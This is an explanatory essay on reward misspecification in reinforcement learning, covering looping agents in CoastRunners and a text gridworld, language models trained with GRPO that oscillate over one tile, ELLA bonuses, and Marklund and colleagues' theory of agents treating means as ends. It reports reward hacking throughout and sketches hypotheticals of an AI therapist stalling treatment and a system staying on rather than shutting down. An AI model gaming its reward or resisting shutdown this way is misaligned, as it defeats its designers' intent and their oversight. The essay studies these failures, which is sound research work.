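OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race.

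The agent turned in a large circle in an isolated lagoon, timing each lap to knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20 per cent more than human players on average, and more than it could have scored by completing the course normally.

DeepMind (2020) describes this as reward shaping, with the agent rewarded for hitting the blocks along the track. In the original post, however, OpenAI used the game's own score as the task reward and added nothing to it. The targets still work like the jump bonus, because a player who races normally hits them on the way and they come back after each hit. But in the level, the bonuses compete with a reward of 10 for the door, whereas the boat had little or nothing to gain by finishing. A smaller reward for each target would have changed nothing,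 because there was no separate reward for the race to compete with the targets.

### Loops that an agent finds first

The threshold of 0.93 determines which policy is best, but an agent may not follow that policy until its estimates are accurate. Before then, it can get stuck in a loop that is worth less than finishing because it finds the loop first.

With the bonus at 0.5 and γ at 0.95, finishing is clearly better. But suppose the agent has learned to hop and has never reached the door. Its estimate for stepping back from the far side of the gap rises towards 0.95 × 5.13, or 4.87, while its estimate for going into the door is still 0. To discover the door, it has to take three steps in a row that it estimates to be worse than turning back. If it explores by taking such a step one time in twenty, it will take all three about once in 8,000 crossings. It eventually reaches the door, and finishing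 then comes to have the higher estimate. With ten steps between the gap and the door, it would in practice never get there.

AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments that Jan Leike and colleagues published in 2017, includes a boat race on a short circuit of tiles. The agent gets a reward each time it steps onto an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow, and the designers intend it to complete laps. But it can also collect the reward repeatedly by stepping onto an arrow tile, stepping back and doing it again. A second, hidden score measures how well the agent does what the designers intended.

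In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned these environments into text. They gave four language models the grid as characters, the name of the agent's symbol and the list of possible moves, but no explanation of the goal or the rewards. Each episode lasted up to 50 steps. They also told one model to complete laps and trained smaller models on the arrow reward.

| Model | Arrow reward | Hidden score |
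|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −19.0 | −14.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B and 14B), after training | about 22 | about 0 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps, while GPT-5-mini ended up moving between two cells. In one episode that Çağatan and Zhao show in detail, GPT-5-mini began doing this after step 36 and continued even though its reasoning included a note that it had been going back and forth. They call this reward hacking, but the model earned less than half as much arrow reward as Qwen3-235B-Thinking, so it did badly at both earning that reward and completing laps. They also call Qwen3-235B-Instruct's result without a stated goal a clear exploit, but its arrow reward was −19.9, so it had not exploited anything. Stating the goal improved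 its result considerably, but it still did much worse than Qwen3-235B-Thinking did without a stated goal.

The trained models fit the usual description of reward hacking better. Before training they scored near the minimum. Training raised their arrow reward to about 22, which they collected by moving back and forth over a single arrow tile, while the hidden score stayed near 0. Çağatan and Zhao saw this at every size from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, although the researchers stopped the largest model's run before it had fully settled.

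The loop was no better than a lap, even by the arrow reward. The trained models got about 22 from the loop, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking got 24 from laps. Çağatan and Zhao argue that the models settled on the loop because they never tried a whole lap. GRPO, the training method, compares several attempts from the same starting point and reinforces those that score better than the rest of the group. If every attempt goes back and forth, GRPO reinforces the most efficient ones and has no lap to compare them with.

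Çağatan and Zhao also tried to get the models to explore more by rewarding more varied output. A low setting made no difference to the loop, and a high setting made the models incoherent. They tested finer credit assignment and prompts that encouraged exploration in other environments, so those tests don't show whether either would help in the boat race.

### Making the loop cost something

An agent gains from repeating a loop only if the total reward for one round is positive. In Klassen's row of positions, every step carries a penalty of 1, so going right and back loses 2. With a bonus of 3 for each step to the right, the agent gains 1 per round, but with a bonus of 1.50 it would lose 0.50. In general, a penalty on every step protects against a loop as long as the bonus is smaller than the total penalty for one round.

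Penalties can also train the agent to end the episode early. Çağatan and Zhao found this in another of the gridworlds, where the agent must reach a goal on an island without stepping into the water. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and reaching either the goal or the water ends the episode. Most of the models they trained headed for the water. The models seem to have misidentified the water as the goal, and training reinforced the error because entering the water quickly brought a smaller total penalty than wandering around.

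*Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019) collects solutions from a contest to control a simulated skeleton with a prosthetic leg. One team says that when it tried adding positive rewards, the agent optimised for "fake rewards". The team therefore added only penalties, for faults such as stiff knees, crossed legs and feet that pointed the wrong way. An agent can avoid a penalty for stiff knees by bending them, but it can't earn anything by bending them again and again. The team also capped the total penalty at 9, below the 10 that the skeleton earned for moving at the correct velocity.

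Another approach is to take back the bonus when the agent undoes its progress. If stepping back over the gap lost the agent as much reward as jumping forward gained, the two would cancel out, apart from a small effect of discounting. *ViStep-RL* (2026), which studies agents that work from images, calls a progress reward *loop-neutral* if it adds up to zero around every closed loop, and proves that only rewards equal to the change in some score have this property. It also claims that any other reward encourages the agent to repeat some cycle, but this is too strong. A flat penalty of 1 on every step isn't loop-neutral, because every loop adds up to less than zero, yet it gives the agent no reason to repeat any loop.

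### Paying each bonus once

The simplest remedy is to give each bonus only once per episode. In the level, the agent would get b for its first forward jump and nothing for later ones. It would then earn b once whether it hopped or finished, but it would get the door's reward only by finishing, so finishing would give a higher total reward however large b was.

When a bonus is given only once, the agent has to be able to tell whether it has already received it. If its table has the same entry for the first jump and the tenth, that entry will mix jumps worth 0.5 with jumps worth nothing, and the agent can't learn that hopping no longer brings a bonus. The designer can fix this by including in the state a record of the bonuses already received.

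A cap above one, like VPT's limit of eight rewarded logs, leaves a shorter version of the same problem. Suppose the designer gives a jump bonus of 1 up to three times, with γ at 0.95. Both extra hops are worth making, since the bonus is above the threshold of 0.93. The agent makes these two needless hops before going to the door and arrives four steps late, a small delay compared with never arriving. It makes sense to set the cap at the number of times the task needs the event.

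Even a bonus that the agent can collect only once can lead it away from the task. Suppose the door is now 4 steps away by the direct route. The designer also rewards an optional item, which the agent can reach on step 2, but a route that passes the item reaches the door only on step 8. With γ = 0.95, the returns are

direct route: 10 × 0.95³ = 8.57

route by way of the item: 0.95b + 10 × 0.95⁷ = 0.95b + 6.98

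The detour is better if b is above 1.67. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.39 is enough, and without discounting, any bonus is enough if the agent still reaches the door in time. As with the loop, a higher γ makes the agent easier to divert. But the damage is limited here, because once the agent has the item, it has nothing more to gain from the detour and heads for the door.

The detour can be dangerous as well as slow. Suppose that after picking up the item, an agent without discounting has a 20 per cent chance of falling into a pit, which would end the episode. The average reward from the door then drops from 10 to 8, so the agent will take the risk for any item with a bonus greater than 2. A level with many optional items can divert the agent many times, even if each item gives its bonus only once.

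### How ELLA keeps sub-tasks from outweighing the goal

ELLA combines the one-time bonus with two rules for problems that the bonus alone doesn't solve. Mirchandani and colleagues designed it for agents that follow instructions such as "put the red ball next to the green key" in BabyAI, a simple grid world. The agent gets a task reward only when it completes the whole instruction. To help it learn, ELLA adds a bonus λ for completing simpler instructions on the way, such as going to the red ball. It gives this bonus at most once per episode for each simple instruction, so the agent can't collect more by repeating one in a loop.

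ELLA also takes the bonuses back when the agent succeeds. If the agent finishes on step N and collected bonuses on certain earlier steps t, its final reward is

task reward − the sum of λ/γ^(N − t) over those steps

Dividing by γ^(N − t) makes up for discounting, since a later deduction would otherwise count for less than the bonus it cancels. In the level with the optional item, a bonus of 2 would make the detour worth 8.88, more than the direct route's 8.57. Under ELLA's rule, the agent would lose 2/0.95⁶, or 2.72, on reaching the door six steps after the item. This would reduce the reward at the door to 7.28 and make the detour worth 6.98, the same as without the bonus, so the agent would take the direct route.

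If ELLA did the same in failed episodes, they would all have a return of zero, and a beginner that always failed would learn nothing from its bonuses. So it lets the agent keep them when it fails. But this creates a new temptation. An agent that has collected a lot of bonuses would have to give them up by finishing, and might do better to stay away from the goal. Mirchandani and colleagues prevent this by keeping λ small:

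λ < γ^H × r_H / number of simple instructions

H is the maximum length of an episode, and r_H is the task reward for succeeding at the last possible moment. Even if the agent completed every simple instruction and then failed, its bonuses would add up to less than the reward for the slowest success.

This limit can be very low. In one of the test tasks, an episode lasts up to 128 steps, there are 36 simple instructions, and the task reward falls from nearly 20 for an immediate success to 2 for one at the last moment. With γ at 0.99, λ would have to be below about 0.015. The limit is so low because it allows for an agent that completes all 36 instructions and a best policy that takes all 128 steps. Mirchandani and colleagues point out that a designer who knows a little more about the task can raise the limit. For example, if the best policy never needed more than 20 steps and no episode offered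 more than five of the simple instructions, λ could be as high as 2.8.

Keeping the total bonuses in a failed episode below the value of a success gives less protection when success depends on luck, because the agent maximizes its average return over many episodes. Suppose a success is worth 10 and a failed episode can earn at most 4 in bonuses. A policy that succeeds half the time and collects no bonuses when it fails averages 5. A policy that succeeds 30% of the time and collects all the bonuses when it fails averages 3 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8, so the agent would choose this one.

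ELLA learns which simple instructions help with which task, so a designer doesn't have to list them. It starts by treating them all as relevant. When the agent succeeds at a task, ELLA records which instructions the agent completed, and keeps those that successes at the same task have in common. But Mirchandani and colleagues first had to train the software to recognise when the agent had completed one, using 15,000 pairs of examples for each kind of instruction.

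They compared ELLA with ordinary training in six kinds of task, with three runs of each method per task. ELLA sped up learning in most of them, including one much like the level in this example, where the agent had to pick up a key of the right colour to open a locked door. It made no difference in a set of tasks that consisted mostly of going to the right object. The gains were marginal in the hardest set, which had more than 1.5 million possible instructions. The agent rarely saw the same instruction twice, so ELLA had few successes to compare and kept giving bonuses for simple instructions that had nothing to do with the task.

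## Bonuses that make a halfway point worth more than the goal

The jump bonus misleads the agent because the agent can jump repeatedly. A state bonus, such as one for every step the agent holds the key, is even easier to collect because the agent only has to remain in that state. The agent may then earn more reward by keeping the key than by using it. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund and colleagues analyse this failure with an example small enough to solve by hand.

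### Three states and two actions

The environment has a common state, a halfway state and a goal, which give true rewards of 0, −1 and M per step, where M is large. The paper calls the last two the instrumental goal and the terminal goal. The agent can move or stay. An attempt to leave the common state succeeds with probability ε, so leaving takes 1/ε steps on average. The agent can move from the halfway state to the goal in one step, and it always returns from the goal to the common state.

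This task never ends, and Marklund and colleagues judge a policy by its long-run average reward per step, without discounting. The first wait happens only once, so it doesn't affect that average.

Suppose M is 20 and the designer adds a bonus of 2 for every step in the halfway state, raising the reward there from −1 to 1. If ε is 0.01, an agent that always moves spends on average 100 steps in the common state, one in the halfway state and one at the goal. Over those 102 steps it earns 21 with the bonus, or 0.21 per step, and 19 in true reward, or 0.19 per step. An agent that stays in the halfway state earns 1 per step with the bonus, but its true average is −1, the lowest of any policy.

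| Average wait | With bonus, finishing | With bonus, staying | True reward, finishing | True reward, staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 1.24 | 1 | 1.12 | −1 |
| 100 steps | 0.21 | 1 | 0.19 | −1 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | −1 |

With a wait of 15 steps, the bonus does no harm. The break-even point is 19 steps, because a round then lasts 21 steps and earns 21, the same as the agent would get by staying for 21 steps. So the designer has to compare the bonus with the goal's reward spread over a whole round, including the wait. If the agent can collect the goal's reward of 20 only once in 102 steps, that reward averages about 0.2 per step, well below the bonus of 1 per step.

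As with the hopping agent, a higher discount factor makes the bonus more dangerous. With a wait of 100 steps and a discount factor of 0.95, an agent in the halfway state does better by making rounds, for a return of 23.4, than by staying, for a return of 20. At 0.99, staying is better, with a return of 100 compared with 40.6 for making rounds.

### How little value it takes

The halfway state costs the agent 1 per step, but it has a high value because the goal is one step away. Marklund and colleagues say that a reward *conflates* reward and value if it is a mixture of the two:

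c × proxy reward + k = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

The agent trains on the proxy reward. The constants c > 0 and k only stretch and shift the scale, which doesn't change which policy is best. The degree of conflation is β, where 0 < β ≤ 1. An undiscounted sum of rewards over an endless task could grow without limit, so the value of a state here adds up how far future rewards lie above or below the best possible average.

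When M = 20 and ε = 0.01, the goal's value is 19.8 higher than the common state's, and the halfway state's value is 18.6 higher. A small share of that 18.6 is enough to turn the loss of 1 into a gain. The proxy in the worked example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 20, is a mixture with β ≈ 0.10.

Theorem 1 of the paper applies when the proxy always conflates reward and value to at least some degree β > 0, however small. For a large enough M and a small enough ε, every policy that maximises the average proxy reward then has an average true reward of −1. The proof uses M > 9/β² and ε < β/3. For a β of 10 per cent, that is an M above 900 and an ε below 1/30, which makes the average wait more than 30 steps.

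These bounds are sufficient but not necessary, as the example with M at 20 shows. The proof also contains the exact condition for staying to win, from which one can work out the smallest degree of conflation that does the damage:

| Average wait | M = 20 | M = 100 | M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 12.6% | 8.2% | 7.2% |
| 100 steps | 6.1% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 steps | 5.1% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

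A larger goal reward M makes the agent easier to mislead here, because the value of the halfway state rises with M while its cost stays at 1. With a fixed bonus, a larger M makes the agent harder to mislead. For a wait of 100 steps, raising M from 20 to 200 would make the bonus of 2 harmless. But raising M doesn't help if the designer sets the bonus as a share of the goal's reward. If the halfway state gives M/20, the break-even wait is 19 steps for every M.

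In the limiting case described earlier, the learned reward equals the value function, so conflation is full (β = 1). Staying is then the better choice once M exceeds 2.33, even if the average wait is only two steps.

The "slight" conflation is small compared with M, but not with the halfway state's own reward. With M at 20 and a wait of 100 steps, an agent that stays gives up 1.19 in task reward per step, and it stays only if the bonus is above about 1.20. More generally, an agent that maximises the average total never gives up more task reward per step than it gains in bonuses. A small bonus can therefore stop the agent from finishing, but it can't make the agent give up much task reward per step.

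Whether staying in the halfway state does harm or merely achieves nothing depends on the penalty for being there. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose counting an agent's performance as detrimental if it is worse than what would have happened without the agent. By this standard, an average reward of −1 is detrimental if the environment would otherwise have remained in the common state. If holding a key carries no penalty, an agent that just stands there with it achieves nothing, but its performance isn't detrimental.

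### Why the behaviour changes all at once

Marklund and colleagues also explain the theorem geometrically. They represent each policy as a point in a triangle, where the point's position shows how the agent divides its time between the three states. Each corner represents spending all the time in one state. With ε at 0.01, the agent can be at the goal for at most one step in 102, so it can't reach most of the triangle. The points it can reach form a thin sliver along the side that joins the common state to the halfway state.

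The sliver is also a triangle. Its corners are the policies of staying in the common state, staying in the halfway state and making rounds. A reward function is a direction in this picture, and the best policy is the corner farthest in that direction. With a large M, the true reward points almost perpendicular to the long side, towards the goal, so making rounds is the farthest corner. But the sliver is so thin that the edge from this corner to the halfway corner is almost parallel to the long side. Turning the reward slightly towards the halfway state therefore makes the halfway corner the farthest.

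As the designer raises the bonus, the agent's behaviour stays the same up to the threshold, then changes abruptly from the best policy to the worst. A designer who tests a bonus just below the threshold will see no sign that a slightly larger one would cause this change.

### What makes a task vulnerable

Marklund and colleagues draw two conditions from the example. The agent can't visit some high-reward states often, and some states it can visit often have a high value but a reward well below average. The researchers expect the failure in many settings that meet both conditions, but they have proved it only for the three-state example.

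If a task's episodes end on success, the first condition holds in an extreme form, because the agent can reach the goal only once. Suppose the agent in the level with the key, the gap and the door gets a bonus of h for every step on which it holds the key. At the door, it can enter for a reward of 10, which ends the episode, or wait forever for a return of h/(1 − γ). Waiting gives a higher return if h is above 10 × (1 − γ), which is 0.5 at a discount factor of 0.95 and 0.1 at 0.99. This threshold is about half the one for the jump bonus, because the agent receives h on every step instead of every second step.

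A flat penalty of more than h on every step would remove this incentive, but it would make no difference in the three-state task, because that task never ends.

The same conditions apply to robot grasping. Suppose a robot arm gets a reward of 10 for putting a cup in a box and 0.5 for every step on which it holds a cup, and that it needs 5 steps to carry the cup to the box. If a full round takes 20 steps, including the time to pick up the next cup, the robot earns 12.5 per round, or 0.63 per step. This is more than the 0.5 per step it would earn by just holding a cup, so it keeps delivering cups. If the next cup takes longer to arrive and a round lasts 45 steps, delivering cups earns only 0.28 per step under the same reward, and the robot does better to hold its first cup indefinitely.

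Whether the stage rewards for opening a cabinet, described earlier, favor finishing the task depends on whether success ends the episode. Including the learned score, which ranges from −0.3 to 0.3, the robot gets at least 2.7 per step in the last stage and at most 2.3 in the stage before it. If the episode continues after success, finishing is best because the robot can stay in the last stage and keep collecting the higher reward. If success ended the episode, a robot with 50 steps left could collect at least 85 by keeping the door open but moving, or at most 3.3 by letting it come to rest.

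Marklund and colleagues describe two hypothetical cases. In the first, an AI therapist treats patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often begins by asking the patient to delay a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then for longer and longer. If a learned reward gives credit for the short delays, the therapist can earn it at every session until the patient is cured and stops coming, so it may never move on to longer delays. In the second case, the designer wants the system to shut down, and the reward gives credit for steps towards shutting down. The system can then earn more reward by staying on and repeating those steps.

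### Evidence from Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine games without access to the score. A person or a program compared pairs of clips, each 25 steps (about 1.7 seconds) long, and a network learned a reward from the choices. During normal training, new comparisons kept correcting the network. In a separate test, the researchers froze the reward network from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

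In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the new agents did much worse than normally trained agents. The network's predicted reward rose during training while the true score collapsed. Marklund and colleagues describe the agents' behavior from videos that accompany the 2018 paper. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, and the predicted reward was high while it moved up. In *Private Eye*, the agent paced left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding.

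The ladder fits the two conditions well. Its top rung is easy to reach and occupy, and it is valuable only because of the key. Marklund and colleagues add that the agent can't return to the goal because the game ends after the level. But Ibarz and colleagues hid the ends of games from the agent and ran play as one continuous episode, so the agent could presumably have tried for the key again in the next game. The goal would then be slow to revisit, as in the three-state example, rather than impossible to revisit. *Private Eye* is a less clear case because the agent sometimes jumped at the window and missed. This suggests that the network also rewarded near misses, which Marklund and colleagues treat as a separate problem.

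These frozen rewards probably weren't learned from human judgments, because Ibarz and colleagues took them from the best of several runs, and only one run per game used human comparisons. In the other runs, a program compared clips by their game score. It didn't account for anything after a clip ended, so human foresight can't explain the reward for climbing the ladder. Ibarz and colleagues instead point to timing. The learned reward matched the score well over long stretches but less well over short ones, and an agent could exploit reward that came at slightly the wrong moment. A network trained only on which clip was better may assign reward to the climb as well as the key. That has the same effect as a hand-designed bonus for climbing, although nobody chose to reward the ladder.

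The runs with human comparisons give more direct evidence that people reward the means to a goal. The contractors were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. But in *Pong* and *Breakout* they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. Ibarz and colleagues also found that people preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This created what they call "reward pits", where the agent kept repeating fruitless behaviour. In *Beamrider*, however, human comparisons worked better than the program's, probably because people were rewarding useful steps.

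Comparisons also give little information about how much better one clip is than another. A choice between rewards of 10 and 11 gives the same label as a choice between 10 and 100. If a network underestimates the goal's reward for this reason, M shrinks relative to the halfway state, and the agent is more likely to stop there.

Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward. During normal training, an agent that had found a loophole soon appeared in the clips being compared, and the comparisons could lower the reward for that behaviour. A hand-designed bonus stays fixed unless the designer watches the agent and changes the code.

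### How far the theorem reaches

Theorem 1 covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues leave a more general theorem, and tests of how the failure appears in real environments, to later work. They say their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real rewards. With three states, a bonus for the halfway state can easily fit the formula, because c, k and β are enough to match three numbers. With thousands of states, the same mixture would have to hold in every state, which would almost never happen when a designer rewards a few chosen skills. Comparing reward per step is therefore more useful than β for hand-designed bonuses.

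The theorem also concerns the best policy for the proxy, which a real agent may not find. In the worked example, an agent that starts in the common state and rarely leaves it may need a lot of training before it learns that staying halfway yields more reward. Training might stop before then, which would hide the fault in the reward.

A designer who sees an agent waiting at a halfway point can usually correct the fault easily, for example by giving the bonus only once, on arrival. Rewarding changes in value instead of value itself also avoids the problem. Marklund and colleagues object that after each correction the agent may find another means to treat as an end. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues more broadly that complex environments have too many possible failures for a designer to list and exclude in advance. Its proof relies on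 different assumptions, though, and doesn't extend Theorem 1 beyond the three states.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a way to automate part of the correction. The method trains an agent on a hand-written reward, then collects comparisons between the agent's attempts and those of a reference policy, such as an older controller. Where the comparisons contradict the reward, the method tends to lower the reward for the rejected attempt rather than raise it for the preferred one. For the robot that won't let go of its cup, a reference policy that boxes even a few cups would supply successful attempts for comparison. The comparisons also cover whole attempts instead of short clips, so a person judging them has to predict less of what happens next.

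On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, this method consistently did better than learning a reward from scratch and needed far fewer comparisons. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulated the comparisons using the true reward, so their results don't show how well the method works when the people making the comparisons give credit for steps toward the goal as well as for reaching it.

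## Bonuses that measure the skill badly or weigh it wrongly

In the examples so far, the agent earned its bonuses by actually jumping the gap or holding the key. But the designer's code for detecting a skill may accept something else. If it counts a jump whenever the agent's feet are off the ground, the agent can earn the bonus by hopping on the spot, away from the gap. A smaller bonus would do less harm, but it still wouldn't teach the agent to cross. Even when the code detects jumps correctly, the rewards can be badly weighted. An agent that earns too much for each jump, or loses too little for a fall, will take risks the designer didn't want, and a more accurate test for jumping won't prevent this.

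### The flipped brick

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The agent sets the speed of nine joints, six in the arm and three in the fingers, and has 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds, to do the task. Popov and colleagues wrote a reward for each stage:

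| Stage | Condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | The fingertips would close inside a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasping | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stacking | The first brick is on the second | 1 |
| Approaching the first brick | Rises as the hand gets closer | 0 to 0.125 |
| Carrying it to the second | Rises as the held brick gets closer to its place | 0.25 to 0.5 |

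With only the reward for stacking, the agent made no progress. With a reward for grasping as well, it learned to grasp, but slowly. Adding a reward for reaching the brick made it learn to grasp much sooner, but it did not progress beyond grasping. It learned the whole task only when Popov and colleagues added the two rewards that rise with distance covered. Training then took fewer than 10 million steps, which 16 real robots could collect in under ten hours. The trained policies stacked the bricks in 95.5 per cent of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

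The test for grasping relies on the brick being 3 cm above the table only when the arm is holding it. While designing the rewards, Popov and colleagues at one point measured the height from the wrong place on the brick, and the agent earned the grasping reward by flipping the brick over. According to DeepMind's later account, they measured from the bottom face, which ends up on top when the brick is flipped. DeepMind describes the reward as depending on the face's height, but the published grasping reward is a fixed amount given when the height exceeds a threshold. If the faulty version worked the same way, an agent that had flipped the brick could not increase its grasping reward by picking it up.

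Popov and colleagues also report an agent that learned to grasp the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. The test for grasping accepted any grip, including useless ones.

In another case, the agent wouldn't stack the brick because it would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before it began to receive the stacking reward. Unlike in the halfway state, holding on isn't the best policy under the published weights. With 100 steps left, an agent that just holds the brick up earns 25 from the grasping reward. If it places the brick and goes 10 steps without reward before the stack counts, it earns 90. But to discover this, it has to try several steps that each bring less reward than it is already getting, much like the agent that found the loop over the gap before it found the door.

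Popov and colleagues avoided most of this reward design by changing where episodes begin. They started each episode at a random point along the path taken by a controller that could already do the task, so the agent often began close to success. Every run then learned the task within a million steps with no reward except the one for stacking. However, the method requires such a controller or a human demonstrator.

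### Larger networks and lower true reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately built nine faulty rewards. Each is a proxy for a true reward they also specified, so they could train an agent on the proxy and measure how well it did on the true reward. Few of the nine are bonuses for a sub-skill, but they have the same faults.

Pan and colleagues call a proxy *misweighted* if it measures the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. The fault is *ontological* if the proxy uses a different quantity to stand for the same idea, such as average speed instead of commuting time, and one of *scope* if it measures the right quantity in too few places or over too short a time. The researchers trained agents to control self-driving cars in traffic, set social-distancing rules in a simulated epidemic, give insulin to a simulated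 diabetic patient and play the Atari game *Riverraid*. They varied the size of the agents' networks by two to four orders of magnitude.

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Kind | Did true reward fall in larger networks? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighted | No | – |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Misweighted | Yes | Yes |
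| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Health counts too little | Misweighted | No | – |
| Epidemic | Political cost doesn't count | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| *Riverraid* | Smooth movement counts too little | Misweighted | No | – |
| *Riverraid* | Survival without shooting replaces score | Ontological | No | – |
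| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Ontological | Yes | No |

In the traffic example where the proxy reward is average speed, cars have to join a highway from a ramp. Small networks learned to let the self-driving car merge, which slowed the others slightly, but larger networks learned to stop it on the ramp. Suppose there are 19 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If it merges, all 20 might average 20 metres per second. If it stops, the other 19 can drive at 22, which raises the average over all 20 cars to 20.9, even though the people in the stopped car never reach their destination.

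Pan and colleagues call a sudden change like this a *phase transition*. In the three-state example, behaviour changed abruptly because the designer raised the bonus. In the traffic example, the reward stays the same, and behaviour changes because a larger network can carry out a policy that a smaller one can't. A designer who tests a reward on small networks may see both the proxy and the true reward improve, without any warning of what a larger network will do.

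Proxy and true reward usually had a strong positive correlation, even when training on the proxy did harm. The exception was average speed used in place of commuting time, which had a negative correlation. Some *Riverraid* agents found a different kind of fault, a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game kept running, so they could survive indefinitely without shooting.

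Only one of the four misweighted proxies did harm as networks grew, compared with four of the other five. This doesn't mean that weights matter less, because a wrong weight changes the best policy only once it crosses a threshold, so the count depends on how wrong the researchers made each weight. The classification is also debatable, since a proxy that ignores political cost gives it a weight of zero and could count as misweighted. In *Riverraid*, training on a proxy that underweighted smooth movement raised both the proxy and true rewards at first, but longer training lowered the true reward.

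Pan and colleagues also tried to detect harmful policies without using the true reward. They compared each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, usually from a smaller network. Each of their three detectors did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one of five tests.

The networks in these experiments were tiny by today's standards; one of the trusted policies had a single hidden layer of four units. Later results are more mixed. In Çağatan and Zhao's boat race, model size made no visible difference to the loop the trained models learned, and the much larger Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which wasn't trained on the arrow reward, completed laps. Greater capability lowers the true reward only when the extra proxy reward comes from a harmful policy that weaker agents can't find or carry out.

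### What a crash should cost

A wrong weight can cause problems even when the test is accurate. For example, a driving simulator can detect collisions without error, but the designer still has to choose how much to penalize them.

Suppose an agent gets 1 for every kilometre it drives, loses C for a crash, and gets 0 for staying parked. Without discounting, an agent that crashes once every D kilometres earns D − C over each D kilometres, so driving earns more than staying parked whenever D is greater than C. With a penalty of 20, for example, an agent that crashes once every 21 kilometres still does better to drive. To make parking the better choice for any agent that crashes more than once every 100,000 kilometres, the penalty has to be 100,000 times the reward for a kilometre.

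Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this kind of test to published work. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers who had designed the rewards. They had enough information to calculate the returns for nine of the ten. In seven of these, a drive that ends in a crash halfway earns more than staying parked. The other two correctly rank staying parked higher, but they still favour driving at crash rates that are far too high. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that even the strictest of the nine rewards would favour driving over parking for a driver that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. However, one of the nine came from a racing video game, for which safety on real roads isn't a fair standard.

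One argument for a small crash penalty is that an untrained agent crashes all the time, so with the correct penalty it may learn to stay parked and never gain the experience to drive safely. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to the correct value as the agent improves. The second suggestion is close to Skinner's shaping, since the easier requirement is temporary.

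The comparison with a parked car is one of eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose. A reward that fails any of the first four is faulty, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

| What to look for | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|
| Shaping without a guarantee or good argument that it is safe | 13 of 19 use shaping, and 2 more arguably do |
| A higher return for behaviour that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 rank a crash above staying parked |
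| Too much tolerance of risk | 9 of 9 accept more crashes than the drunk teenager has |
| Loopholes that agents learn to exploit | No catastrophic ones, but at least one subtle one |
| Something important that has no effect on the reward | No count, but passenger comfort is an example |
| Two terms that measure the same thing | No count, but crash penalties and repair costs can overlap |
| Tuning the reward by trial and error | 8 of 8 whose designers described the process |
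| An incomplete description of the task | 9 of 10 |

Missing and overlapping terms are both weighting faults. An outcome with no term has a weight of zero, and if two terms count damage to the car, that damage probably has a higher weight than the designer intended.

The shaping rewards in these papers are mostly sub-skill bonuses and penalties. They encourage the car to stay near the centre of the lane, pass other vehicles, keep its distance, steer straight or avoid changing lanes. Each of these can be bad driving in some situations. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also applies when the car changes lanes to avoid an erratic pedestrian.

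Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, eight were among the thirteen with clear shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the task reward or discussed whether it could change the best policy. Only two acknowledged using shaping, and one of these reported that its cars failed to take the best racing line partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track (the subtle loophole in the table). Knox and colleagues advise designers to define the task and shaping rewards separately and report the return for each. Otherwise, when a car crashes, readers can't tell whether the agent learned badly or learned what the reward encouraged.

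### Tuning by trial and error

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92 per cent said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. Designers who work this way probably see and fix the worst loopholes, but they can also end up with a reward that works only with the algorithm and settings they happened to use.

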